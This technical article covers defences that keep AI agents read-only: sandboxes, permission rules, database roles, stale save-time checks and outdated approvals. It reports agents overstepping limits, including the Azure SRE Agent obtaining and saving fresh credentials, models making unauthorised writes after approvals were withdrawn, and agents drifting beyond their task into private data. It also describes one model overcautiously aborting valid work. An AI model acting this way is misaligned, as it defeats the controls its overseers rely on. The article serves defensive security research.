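A sandbox is a boundary the operating system enforces around a running process. It limits which files the process can change and which network addresses it can reach. It acts when the process tries to open a file or make a connection, so it doesn't need to interpret the command. A script disguised to pass the dispatcher's text rules still can't write to a protected folder.

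Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. By default, these commands can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code's file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside the sandbox.

The gap exists because Claude Code runs shell commands and edits files in different processes. It starts a new process to run a shell command, and it can place that process inside the sandbox. When the model calls `Edit` or `Write`, the main Claude Code program changes the file itself, outside the sandbox and with the full access of the person who started it. The agent's editing tools can therefore still change a folder that is closed to every shell command.

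Permission rules have the opposite gap. A rule that denies edits to a folder applies to the built-in editing tools and to file commands that Claude Code recognises in the shell. It can't by itself stop a Python script from changing a file, because the command's text may not name the file. Protecting a folder therefore requires a permission rule for the file tools and a sandbox for the shell. Claude Code adds the paths from permission rules to the sandbox's configuration, so a rule against editing a folder can cover both routes if the sandbox is on. A restriction written only in the sandbox settings doesn't control the file tools.

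A company can close the gap by putting the whole agent program inside a boundary. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares several ways to do this, including a container, a virtual machine and a tool called the sandbox runtime. Each puts the file tools, local MCP servers and hooks inside the same boundary as the shell. Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended runs. The larger boundary must still block writes to any files the agent shouldn't change. If a container includes the project folder with write access, the agent can change the project.

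OpenClaw combines a read-only mount with a shorter tool list. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* describes the setting `workspaceAccess: "ro"`, which mounts the agent's working folder as read-only inside the sandbox, so the operating system rejects writes to it. The same setting disables `write`, `edit` and `apply_patch`. OpenClaw recommends also denying `exec` and `process`, and its sample read-only agent allows only `read`. An error in the tool list doesn't immediately expose the folder to writes, because the mount is still read-only.

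The mount protects files in that folder. The support desk's tickets are in another company's database, and a sandbox on the agent's machine can only permit or refuse the connection to it. As with AgentBound's network permissions, a connection that allows searches may allow updates too. A sandbox can still help by blocking shell commands from reaching the ticket system, so that the agent has to use the tools and pass their checks.

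Sandboxes are also easy to leave off or open by mistake. Claude Code's is off by default. If a user turns it on but a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless it is set to exit instead. When a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. In some modes a person or a classifier reviews that request, but a rule that already allows the command also approves the retry. `dontAsk` mode normally refuses the retry, and a separate setting disables retries outside the sandbox.

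Users who can't override a denial may still be able to widen or bypass the sandbox. The University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that they can't override a denial in managed settings, but that they can widen the sandbox's file access because its file lists merge across settings files. Administrators can prevent some of this with additional locks. OpenClaw has an "elevated" setting that runs `exec` outside the sandbox for approved users, but it can't override a rule that denies `exec`.

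An agent that can write to its own configuration files may be able to loosen its restrictions. Anthropic warns that a session with such access could save permission rules, hooks or tool servers that take effect the next time someone starts Claude Code. A read-only agent's settings should therefore be outside any folder it can change, including any scratch folder it needs for its work.

### The credential and the database role

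The ticket system checks the account's permissions when a request arrives. If the account is read-only, the system refuses an update whether it came from `update_ticket`, a shell command or a tool with a misleading name. A database can apply the same restriction through a role, a named set of permissions attached to an account. A role that can select rows but not change them blocks ordinary updates however the model phrases the query, but a stored function that runs with its owner's permissions may still change rows.

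This check is close to the commit point, and only the service's administrator can change it. But the agent's author picks the account, so a company should limit which accounts each author can select.

A read-only account is hard to set up when the agent shares an identity with a person. At Cloudflare, agents act with the permissions of the employee who uses them, so an employee's agent can close any issue the employee can close, unless another control stops it. Roe-Meschke and Johnson say the company decided against separate agent accounts because they would create a second set of permissions to manage and would obscure who is responsible for each agent. That is reasonable for agents that assist people throughout the day. The morning report does one job and needs no write access, so a separate read-only account is simpler and safer for it.

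The restriction also fails if the agent can obtain a stronger credential. During an early test of the Azure SRE Agent, its short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent worked out the login process from its own source code, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for later use. Microsoft now keeps real credentials outside the environment where the agent runs its tools. For its cloud sessions, Anthropic also keeps the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and gives the session a more limited one.

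An account's permissions don't show why a request was made. If the morning report and a ticket-closing agent share one service account, the ticket system can't apply the read-only flag to just one of them. It also can't protect the unread mark if its designers treat opening a ticket and clearing the mark as a single read.

### Which place still blocks the write

The table covers each place separately, for a write to the ticket system. A wrong label means the provider marked a tool as read-only although it changes tickets. An edited configuration means someone turned off the agent's read-only flag and restored `update_ticket`. Another route means the agent uses a shell command to contact the ticket system. An over-powerful credential means the account can change tickets even though the agent shouldn't.

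No single place blocks the write in all four cases. A read-only account blocks it in most of them, but if the account has too many permissions, the host or a gateway has to stop the call. A company with time for only two controls should therefore choose a read-only account and a rule, which the author cannot change, that allows only the reading tools the company has examined.

| Place | Wrong label | Edited configuration | Another route | Over-powerful credential |
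|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | No | No | No | No; the model may comply, but no program enforces it |
| List of tools | Not if the list relies on the label | Not if the author controls the list | Only if the list also omits the shell | Yes, if it omits every writing tool |
| Program that dispatches calls | Not if its rule relies on the label | Yes, if administrators control the rule | Only if a rule also refuses the shell | Yes, for the calls it denies |
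| Gateway | Only if the company has classified the tool correctly itself | Yes, if its policy is separate from the configuration | No, if the command bypasses the gateway | Yes, for the calls it receives and denies |
| Sandbox | No, if it permits the connection that reads need | No, for the same reason | Yes, if it keeps shell commands away from the ticket system | No, if it permits the connection |
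| Account without write permission | Yes, if the ticket system treats the change as a write | Yes, unless the edit also selects a stronger account | Yes, if the command uses the same account | No; the missing restriction is the failure |

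## Why a check made at save time goes out of date

A company can also apply the read-only rule when the author saves the agent, before any run. If the author of the morning report saves it at 09:00 on a Monday, the first run is 21 hours away, and the author is still looking at the settings and can fix a mistake.

### What a save-time check does well

Suppose the policy forbids write tools on any agent flagged read-only, and the agent's author has left `update_ticket` on the list. The editor rejects the save and shows the author which tool broke which rule. The author removes the tool and saves again within a minute. If the company instead checks only when the agent calls the tool at 06:00, the model receives the refusal as an error message. The author may never see it, and the manager may get a poorer report or none.

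A check of the whole configuration also covers tools that the agent seldom uses. An execution-time check examines only the calls the model makes, so a forbidden tool could stay on the list for months before an unusual ticket led the model to call it. Programmers get a similar benefit from static analysis, which searches source code for faults without running the program. Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* (2008), credit static analysis with covering all the code, adding no delay when the program runs, and finding faults before deployment. But static analysis can report faults that aren't there, because some of the information it needs exists only at run time. Similarly, a strict save-time check rejects an agent with `update_ticket` on its list even if the agent would never have called it.

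Surapani and colleagues recommend registering each agent with its owner, operator, creation time, and the tools and policies that apply to it. A successful save is a convenient time to write that entry. The entry should include the policy version, since an investigator can't interpret "passed" without knowing which rules the agent passed.

That record will always be accurate about Monday at 09:00, but anyone who uses it to justify a write on Thursday is making a further assumption. SANS, a security training organisation, describes this as assuming that nothing affecting the validity of a security assertion changes between the check and the operation that depends on it.

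### Remembered checks in older systems

Programmers encountered this problem long before agents existed. Tsafrir and colleagues quote McPhee, who wrote in 1974 that a control program carries out an invalid operation if someone deliberately changes the checked values between a validity check and the operation connected with it. Security texts now call this flaw time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU.

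In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. A system can run faster if it remembers the result of an earlier check, but Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to examine such proposals sceptically. They also required the system to update remembered results systematically when someone's authority changes. A save-time check is a remembered result whenever later runs depend on it, so a platform that never updates it does not meet this requirement.

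A list of current permissions does not show what access a user could gain later. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever reach a certain file, someone must check whether he has access now, whether he can change the file's permissions, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. Similarly, whether the support-desk agent could ever close a ticket depends on who can edit its tools, its flag and its account.

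Withdrawing access from someone who is already using a file is even harder. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that letting them finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting them off immediately may cause severe disruption. An administrator who makes a workspace read-only at 06:02, two minutes into the morning run, must likewise either let the run finish or stop it partway through.

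In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, Bishop and Dilger (1996) describe the standard example of the flaw. A program that runs with full administrative rights has to save data in a file for an ordinary user, and it should write only to files that this user could change without its help. The program therefore checks with the operating system whether the user may write to the file with a given name and, if so, opens the file with that name and writes. But between the check and the opening, the name may have come to refer to a different file, perhaps a protected one. The program then writes to a file it never checked, even though its check of the first file was correct.

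According to Bishop and Dilger, an attacker can exploit this only if two conditions hold. The programming condition is that a program performs two operations with an interval between them, and the second depends on an assumption created by the first. The environmental condition is that the attacker can make that assumption false during the interval. The same program may therefore be vulnerable on one computer but safe on another where the attacker can't alter the folder containing the file.

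A check made at save time can go out of date if a name comes to refer to a different object, or if the object keeps its name but its contents change. Agents are exposed to both problems because their configurations usually refer to tools by name, so a call to `read_ticket` runs whatever code the provider has deployed at the time.

A file's full name is a path through several folders, and changing any folder on the path can change which file the name reaches. Bishop and Dilger prove this with a function w(I, x), which is true if some untrusted user can change what x refers to during the interval I. For a file f inside folder b, itself inside folder a:

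w(I, a/b/f) = w(I, a) or w(I, b) or w(I, f)

An agent's tools can depend on a chain of settings and code, which may run from the workspace's default settings through the project's settings and the provider's tool list to the code behind each tool name. A save-time check on that code gives little assurance if someone can still change an earlier part of the chain.

But their proof covers only changes by untrusted users, because they assume trusted users will leave the name alone. That assumption doesn't suit agents, because the administrator who changes a policy and the colleague who restores a backup are trusted, and changing stored settings is part of their work.

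The intervals also differ greatly in length. Tsafrir and colleagues explain that attackers had learned to prolong the interval in these file flaws, which were commonly believed to be hard to exploit because it usually lasted only milliseconds. They cite a count of security advisories from 2000 to 2004 that found 20 reports of such races, 11 of which allowed an attacker to gain full administrative access. With a scheduled agent, the interval is at least hours long, and ordinary work continues during it.

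Research on language-model agents has mostly examined checks that go out of date over shorter intervals. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists two papers on this flaw and names *Mind the Gap* (2025) as the first study dedicated to it in such agents. In that study, a model labelled every ordered pair of tools according to whether the first could check something that the second then used. Both calls occur within one run, and something outside the agent, such as a file or a web page, changes between them. A save-time check goes out of date because the agent's own permission to act has changed, and the check may be months old by then.

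### The condition for relying on an earlier check

Let S be the state of affairs at save time: the configuration, the behaviour of the tools, the account's permissions and the policy in force. Let S′ be the same things when the action takes effect. Let F be the set of facts that determine the result of the check, including the policy's own rules. The earlier result carries over under this condition:

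If pass(S), and f(S) = f(S′) for every fact f in F, then pass(S′).

This holds because nothing outside F can affect the result. If one fact in F differs, the earlier pass no longer proves anything about S′. The agent might still comply, but establishing that requires a new check. For example, an author who removes a tool with write access makes the configuration safer, but also changes a fact in F.

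S and S′ don't have to be identical. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give the example of a data snapshot that an agent has read as validated and ready for promotion. An audit update and a failed validation would each give the snapshot a new version number, but the snapshot stays eligible after the audit update, whereas promoting it after the failed validation may be unsafe. Comparing version numbers flags both changes, while checking the facts that govern promotion can distinguish them.

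The support desk's configuration could raise the same false alarm. If the author corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions, the configuration gets a new version number, though no fact in F has changed. Version numbers can also miss a real change. If the provider alters `read_ticket` so that it clears the unread mark, the stored configuration keeps its old number.

What belongs in F depends on why the platform accepts the agent. If it accepts the agent because no tool on its list can write, F should include the list and the behaviour of each tool. If it accepts the agent because the account can't write, F should include the account's permissions. If it accepts the agent because the agent's instructions forbid writes, F should include both the instructions and the choice of model, since another model may follow the instructions less reliably. Surapani and colleagues list a change of prompt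 or model among the events after which an organisation should consider revoking an agent's authority.

A check can go out of date only if it was correct when it was made. If `read_ticket` already cleared the unread mark on Monday and the platform relied on a label marking it read-only, the check was wrong from the start, and repeating it would give the same wrong answer. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which proposes a way to combine security controls for agents, warns of a related omission, in which a review that covers only the names of registered tools can miss effects the agent can reach by other routes, and so leave out part of F.

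### Five kinds of change

For the support-desk agent, F contains at least five facts, and each can change after the save.

| Change after the save | Fact that differs | Ordinary cause | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the flag by a route that skips the check | The read-only flag | An import script or a restored backup | No, though anyone who can write to the database could do it deliberately |
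| The agent inherits a new tool | The list of tools | An administrator extends the workspace's default set | No, though a hostile provider could add a tool to a set that updates automatically |
| A tool behaves differently under the same name | What the tool does | The provider releases a new version | No, though a hostile provider could hide a write this way |
| The account gains rights | The account's permissions | Another program needs to write through the same account | No, though an intruder with an administrator's login could grant them |
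| The policy becomes stricter | The rules | A new company decision | No, and an attacker gains nothing by tightening it |

None of the five needs an attacker. This is the main difference from the file example, where the harm normally depends on someone choosing a damaging file and substituting it at the right moment. *CONTINUITY* also lists a case closer to the file example, in which one caller replaces another, usually deliberately, after a system has issued a permit.

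Restoring a backup can undo a correct setting. Suppose the author turned on the read-only flag in March, and in April an administrator restores all agents from a February copy. The flag is off again, so a host that relies on it to refuse `update_ticket` stops refusing. The author's last successful save was valid, and the editor still has a record of it.

Inherited tools are harder to notice because the agent's own record may not change. An author who selects "all tools from the ticket system" stores a reference to a set, and whoever controls the set can enlarge it. Surapani and colleagues call this tool-set drift. They give the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments without anyone deploying new code. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults explains why such an addition can go unnoticed. A mistake in an allow list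 tends to block legitimate work, so people complain, but a mistake in a deny list tends to allow too much, which gives nobody a reason to complain in normal use.

The third kind of change corresponds to Bishop and Dilger's altered object. Surapani and colleagues call it implementation drift when a tool's declared inputs and description no longer match what it does. The provider may consider the new behaviour an improvement. For example, a ticket system that starts assigning each ticket to whoever opens it might save human staff a click, but the support-desk agent would then assign itself every ticket it reads.

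An account can gain permissions for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose the platform accepted `update_ticket` on the list because the service account didn't have write permission. A month later, an administrator gives the account write permission so that a billing program can close tickets for paid invoices, but nothing on the agent's page changes.

Two changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined. A new tool that writes data can't change anything while the account is read-only, and extra rights on the account do little while the agent has only reading tools. If the provider adds the tool and the administrator grants the rights, the agent can close tickets, even though each of them may have correctly judged their own change to be safe. Neither of them saved the agent, so no save-time check tested the combination.

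Unlike the other four, a stricter policy leaves the agent itself unchanged. An agent that complied on Monday may now be in breach even though its configuration, tools and account are the same.

### The runs between a policy change and the next save

We can calculate the size of this last problem for the support desk. Suppose the company lets ticket agents write this time, so the author leaves the read-only flag off and keeps `update_ticket`. The platform checks configurations only when someone saves them, and the service account can change tickets the whole time.

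| Time | Event | Does the policy allow the agent's write access? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The author saves the agent, and the check passes | Yes |
| Tuesday and Wednesday 06:00 | Two runs | Yes |
| Wednesday 14:00 | An administrator makes the workspace read-only | No, from this moment |
| Thursday, Friday, Saturday, Sunday and Monday 06:00 | Five runs | No |
| Monday 09:00 | An editor changes the agent, and the check fails | No |

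Five daily runs keep write access after the company has withdrawn it. More generally, the affected runs are those that start after the policy change and before the next save that applies the new policy to the agent. A more frequent schedule produces more of them. An agent that runs at half past every hour would make 115 runs between Wednesday at 14:00 and the following Monday at 09:00.

People edit an agent only when it gives trouble, so the most reliable agents in a workspace may have the oldest checks. If nobody ever edits this agent, it keeps its write access indefinitely.

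The model could make a forbidden write in any of the five runs, but it might make none. If, for illustration, each run had an independent 10% chance of changing a ticket, the chance of at least one change in five runs would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The real chance per run would depend on the model, the instructions and the tickets.

The problem may continue after the second Monday. An editor who only wants to change the report's heading could have the save refused because of `update_ticket`, a tool the editor has never looked at. If the editor then closes the page without saving, the previous configuration stays in storage, and in many designs it would run again on Tuesday at 06:00. The count of five is correct only if the editor removes the tool and saves successfully, or if the platform suspends an agent whose new version fails the check.

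Meanwhile, the administrator has reason to think every agent is read-only. The workspace's settings page has shown "read-only" since Wednesday, and every agent saved since then complies. To find the agents that don't, the administrator would need a list showing when each agent was last checked or which policy version it was checked against.

### Policy at design time and control at call time

Surapani and colleagues describe a wider version of this problem, which they call the runtime enforcement gap, between the policies an organisation states when it designs an agent and the controls that apply when the agent calls a tool. Many systems let an organisation state a rule such as "use only approved tools" but have no program that reliably intercepts the final operation and checks whether it is authorised for that task.

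They identify three common arrangements that leave the gap open. Under front-loaded authorisation, someone approves a broad tool or account before work begins, without knowing which calls the agent will make. A save-time check with no later control works this way, so Monday's approval has to cover every call in every later run. Under inventory-only restriction, the organisation shortens the list of tools but doesn't examine the calls to those that remain, so a tool like `execute_sql` could still write. In the third arrangement, the organisation monitors actions after they happen, which is too late to stop a write.

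Expiring credentials do not limit the age of a check. Surapani and colleagues compare two deployable designs, one based on MCP and one on Amazon's Bedrock agent service, and rate both fairly well for time limits because the credentials are short-lived. They add that the credentials expire after a set time, regardless of the state of the task. For the morning report, a one-hour token obtained on Thursday expires that day, and on Friday the host obtains another with the same rights, still based on Monday's decision to allow writes.

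On Bedrock, every call is also checked against the permissions attached to the agent's role. If the administrator had written Wednesday's restriction into those permissions, it would have applied to Thursday's run. If the restriction is only in the rules that the editor applies on saving, it has no effect on the agent until Monday.

The review draws on 89 sources and compares designs. It doesn't measure how often outdated checks lead to unwanted writes, and it claims no incident data for the designs it rates. According to the review, the hardest part of the gap is deciding whether a particular call serves the task that a particular person delegated, because permissions are defined by operation, while people describe the goals they want met. A read-only rule mostly avoids that difficulty. To refuse every write, a program must check which agent is calling, whether the call writes and what the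 policy is now, but it doesn't need to check the call's purpose.

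## Outdated approvals, mismatched approvals and agents that exceed their task

A program can recheck a ban on all writes without knowing why the agent made a call. Rules that allow some writes are harder to recheck. Suppose the support desk adds another agent that may close tickets if the manager approves. An approval is a recorded permission for an action, which can come from a person's click, an entry on an allow list or a passed save-time check. The agent can still do something nobody agreed to, in three ways:

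- The approval is outdated. The manager approves closing ticket 4112 at 17:00, the customer writes at 20:00 that the fault has returned, and the agent closes the ticket at 06:00.
- The approval is mismatched. The manager approves closing ticket 4112, but the host records only that she approved `update_ticket`, and the agent closes ticket 4121 instead. Nothing changed in between, and her approval never covered ticket 4121.
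- The agent exceeds its task. The manager asks for a list of tickets that look ready to close. The agent reads the tickets, looks up the customers' payment histories for context and then emails the customers. Its account permits every one of these calls, but the manager wanted only a list.

| Failure | Situation when the agent acts | Does repeating the same check catch it? | What a check has to compare |
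|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated approval | A fact behind the approval has changed | Yes, if the check reads that fact | The current facts with those behind the approval |
| Mismatched approval | The approval is still valid, but for another action | No | The exact action with the approved one |
| Exceeded task | The rules allow each call separately | No | The call, and those before it, with the task |

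If the host's rule is "the manager has approved closing this ticket", it will pass again at 06:00, because the customer's message didn't alter her approval. To catch the outdated approval, the host would also have to check the ticket's latest messages. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* attributes permissions that a system checks once and never rechecks to a different root cause from permitted actions that nobody intended at that moment. A company should therefore not expect an execution-time check for outdated permissions to keep an agent on task.

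### Seventeen fixed flaws

Vendors' security advisories show that the first two failures occur in real products. Igor Santos-Grueiro reviewed 17 advisories for the autumn 2026 version of his paper *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. They cover OpenClaw, Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. To be included, an advisory had to name a fixed version, an approval or policy, and a lasting effect outside the scope of that approval or policy. He set these rules before reading the advisories, and excluded forged approvals, command-parsing errors and actions that ran without approval.

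In five of the 17, something changed between the approval and the action:

| What someone had approved | What changed | What the fix checks |
|---|---|---|
| An entry for an MCP server (Cursor) | The command stored in the entry | Whether the entry has changed, in which case Cursor asks for a new approval |
| A command that runs a script (OpenClaw) | The script's contents | Whether the script matches a snapshot from the time of approval |
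| A command that names a program (OpenClaw) | The search path, so that the name led to another program | Whether the name still leads to the approved program |
| A working directory (OpenClaw) | The target of a link, so that the same path led elsewhere | Whether the directory is a link |
| An action waiting in a queue (OpenClaw) | The policy, which had become stricter | Whether the policy allows the action when OpenClaw delivers it |

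The last row is closest to the support desk's problem on Wednesday afternoon, when the administrator made the workspace read-only. Neither the queued action nor the machine it would run on had changed, so rereading the current policy is enough to catch this case. In the rows about the script and the search path, rechecking the command's text would find nothing wrong because the text was the same. The fixes had to compare the script itself, or the program that the command name resolved to.

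Even with the fix for the queue, a policy change could still come too late. OpenClaw checks the policy when it delivers the action to the machine that will carry it out, and the machine acts slightly later.

In the other twelve advisories, the product did more than the approval named, displayed or recorded, even without a later change. In one, Cursor's installation dialog left out some of a command's arguments, so the user agreed to less than the program ran. Other approvals were reusable and too broad. After a user allowed one exact command, OpenClaw accepted the same program with other arguments. An approval for one directory also worked in another. Some advisories involved mistaken identity. For example, Claude Code could load the latest version of a plugin from a branch whose name matched the exact version the user had approved.

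For half of these twelve, the vendor's fix displays or records more detail, so that the approval covers a specific action. For the rest, the fix compares the action about to run with the approved one. Neither kind of fix repeats the old check, which in OpenClaw would have found an approval for the program however many times it ran.

The vendors' classifications support this division. They filed four of the five changed cases, and none of the twelve unchanged ones, under the standard catalogue number for time-of-check to time-of-use flaws. A search of an advisory database for that number would therefore miss most of the cases in which an agent acted beyond its approval.

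The 17 advisories are too few and too uneven to give a failure rate. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, which may reflect how closely people have examined it as much as how often it fails. Advisories also exclude flaws that nobody has reported or fixed. Some of the sorting is a matter of judgement. Santos-Grueiro left out four more advisories because their interpretation was contestable, and a language model that applied his inclusion rules separately matched 18 of 21 decisions. The review shows that both failures have reached users, and that a large share of the known cases came from approvals that were too broad from the start.

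Older software has the same weakness. Santos-Grueiro also cites a 2024 flaw that let Jenkins, a program that automates software builds, rerun a script after someone had revoked the script's approval.

### What agent frameworks reread before acting

Many companies build agents on a framework, a library that supplies the loop between the model and its tools. If the framework doesn't recheck an approval, every agent built on it inherits the omission unless its developer adds a check. Santos-Grueiro examined the approval steps in several frameworks, and two of them reread neither the approval policy nor the state of the outside service when the tool runs:

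- LangChain's approval step pauses the agent, collects a person's decisions and matches them to the waiting calls by position. It then runs the approved calls.
- The OpenHands SDK, a toolkit for coding agents, runs every waiting action once the user has confirmed.

In both, the request waits until the person replies. Suppose an agent asks at 06:02 to close a ticket, and the manager sees the request at 09:00. She decides based on the ticket as it stood at 06:02. If the customer has written since then, LangChain will still close the ticket when she clicks "approve".

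Santos-Grueiro tested this in LangChain with five models and five cases in which the ticket's owner changed something while a write was waiting. The agent reached the change in 23 of the 25 runs, with 28 writes waiting in total. LangChain carried out all 28, although the approvals no longer covered them. The choice of model made no difference, because LangChain gives the model no turn between the change and the write.

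An agent can also make its own approval outdated. In another case, each of the five models put two writes to the same ticket into one message, and a person approved both for version 7. The first write created version 8, but LangChain still carried out the second all five times, under the approval for version 7. Whether that matters depends on the policy. The manager may not mind if the writes affect different fields, but if the first write reassigns the ticket, she may not want the second.

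Two other products each recheck one kind of fact on one kind of call at execution time. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties each decision to the identifier of the call and a fingerprint of its arguments, and looks the decision up when the tool runs. This addresses mismatched approvals, since a call with different arguments has a different fingerprint. According to its documentation, Claude Code checks again where a file path leads when the program opens the file, which addresses retargeted links.

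These findings apply to the versions Santos-Grueiro examined, and a new release could behave differently. They also cover only the framework, and the ticket system may still refuse the write.

### Whether models notice a withdrawn approval

A model might make up for a missing check by noticing that an approval has lapsed and stopping. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks, each of which ended in a lasting change to a service. The instructions stated the rule plainly: the agent could make the change only while the approval, and the conditions under which someone gave it, still held. When the agent's first preparation or write returned, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. There were three versions of each test:

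- Silent: the agent received no signal.
- Notice: a factual message about the change arrived with the result of the agent's preparation step.
- Status tool: the agent could ask at any time whether the approval still held, but nobody told it to.

The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task by making an unauthorised change, with no program in place to stop it.

| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the model used the status tool after the change |
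|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

Without a signal, every model usually went ahead. No tool revealed some of the changes, but the agents could have discovered 14 of the 36 with the reading tools they already had. Most of the models still made the unauthorised change in the majority of those 14 cases: GPT in 8, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 it answered.

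A notice nearly eliminated the problem for GPT, Fable and Sonnet. It helped Gemma less and Qwen least, partly because in 12 of its 15 failures Qwen sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. Santos-Grueiro also compared pairs of runs that were identical up to the change. GPT's unauthorised completions fell from 17 to 0 in 20 pairs, and Sonnet's fell from 29 to 0 in 34, so the notice itself seems to explain the improvement.

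The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT used it in almost every run, and its failures fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet used it in a third of its runs and still failed in 22. In a separate set of coding tasks, the instructions named a command for checking whether permission to publish still stood. The owner silently withdrew that permission in 12 runs by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, and no model, not even GPT, used the command before first trying to publish.

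Explicit warnings can also make a model too cautious. In another test, the model saw a record with a flag showing whether it was still valid, and could only commit the change or abort. Qwen committed 207 of 215 invalid records. GPT committed only 4, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones, on the grounds that it could not check again.

The figures for Fable cover only the runs that Anthropic's service answered. The service refused the others under a category for cyber misuse that also catches harmless security work. Refusals varied by task, so the remaining runs are not a random sample. The tasks were synthetic, and each model did each task only once per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

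The gap between the silent and notice columns is the useful result for a scheduled agent. Companies seldom send notices to agents. When the administrator makes the workspace read-only on Wednesday afternoon, the support-desk agent isn't running, and on Thursday it starts a new conversation with the old instructions. Unless the host adds the new policy to those instructions, the agent is in the silent condition every morning. A notice would be easy to add and would probably prevent many refused calls. But it can't replace a check by the ticket system, because someone may withdraw an approval after the model last checked it. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the receiving service checks for a current approval in the same step as the write.

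### Changes within a single run

In *Mind the Gap* (August 2025), Lilienthal and Hong introduced TOCTOU-Bench, a set of tests for studying changes between two calls in the same run. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test suite with simulated bank, Slack, travel and office accounts, and kept the 66 ordinary tasks that need at least two tool calls. They then read each task's correct sequence of calls and labelled the task vulnerable if an early call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged. By this test, 56 of the 66 were vulnerable.

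The label means only that a gap exists, whether or not anything went wrong in it. An agent that reads an account balance and then makes a payment gets the label even if the balance never changes. The count is best read as a sign of how often agents look first and act later.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent's model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
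- An automatic monitor, which watched for risky pairs of tools, found 25% of the vulnerable sequences among the reference solutions and 14% among the sequences that GPT-4o planned itself. The monitor relied on descriptions of the tools alone, whereas the people who labelled the tasks had also considered the request and the plan.
- Merging two risky calls into one tool cut the average time between them, in the Slack tasks, from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

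With all three in place, the share of executed runs with a flaw fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap between the two calls shrank by 95%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the hand labels, under which 55 of the 66 original plans were vulnerable. It may include only the flaws that the weak automatic monitor could find. In a set of 66 tasks, a fall of four percentage points is about three runs.

This early work used only one model, which is now old. Its most effective defence doesn't help with a check made at save time, because a developer can merge two calls that happen a second apart but can't merge a save with a write that happens days later. Since then, researchers have moved from detecting risky plans towards refusing the action itself. Santos-Grueiro compares his design with nearly twenty related mechanisms, most of them from 2026.

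The largest follow-up on short intervals concerns agents that operate web pages. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, published in March, tested ten open-source browser agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. A browser agent looks at a page, spends several seconds choosing an action and then performs it, while the page keeps changing. The researchers studied three kinds of change:

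- The layout changes. A subscription pop-up appears over the link the agent meant to click.
- The data change. The user asks for a ticket that costs no more than $600, the agent sees a price of $500, and the price rises to $700 before it clicks "buy".
- Something expires. A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it.

Seven of the ten agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, withstood the layout changes but failed in all nine cases about data and expiry. They select a page element by its identity, not its position on the screen, so a pop-up can't intercept the click. But identifying the "buy" button correctly doesn't help if the price beside it has changed, just as having the right ticket number doesn't help if the customer has reopened the ticket.

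As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues added a program that records changes to the page while the agent is planning and, just before the click, cancels the action if there were any. They tested it on one of the ten agents, OpenAI's sample computer-using agent, with ten runs per case. The agent failed in every case without the program and in none with it, and the checks added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no measurable difference.

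A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the last check and the click, because browsers offer no way to do both in one step. The check also flags changes that don't matter, so a new advertisement on the page can stop a harmless click, much as correcting a spelling mistake changes an agent's version number. The program then alerts the user, which works if someone is at the screen. An agent running unattended at 06:00 would need to look at the page again and make a new plan.

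### Agents that exceed their task

An agent can exceed its task even when its approval is current and each call matches that approval. Two research groups studied this in 2026, and both call it authorisation drift, though they define it differently. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that overstep with no attacker involved, because more access seems useful. In its opening example, a user asks for a follow-up email to a client whose contact record is already in the conversation. The agent also looks through the private sales history and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

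The group built 648 tasks in seven fields, including finance, security and office work. Each task can be done within its limits, with some effort, but also has a tempting shortcut outside them. The limits concern the data the agent may see, the tools it may use, the scope of the job and when it should stop. The temptation comes from the results of permitted calls. For example, a record might include a detail that makes a further, unauthorised search seem like the natural next step, but no instruction to make one. A run counts as drifting if the agent makes any call on a prepared list of violations.

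The researchers tested 13 models and collected 25,207 runs in all. The table shows six of the models using ordinary tool calling and no extra planning software.

| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed it without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
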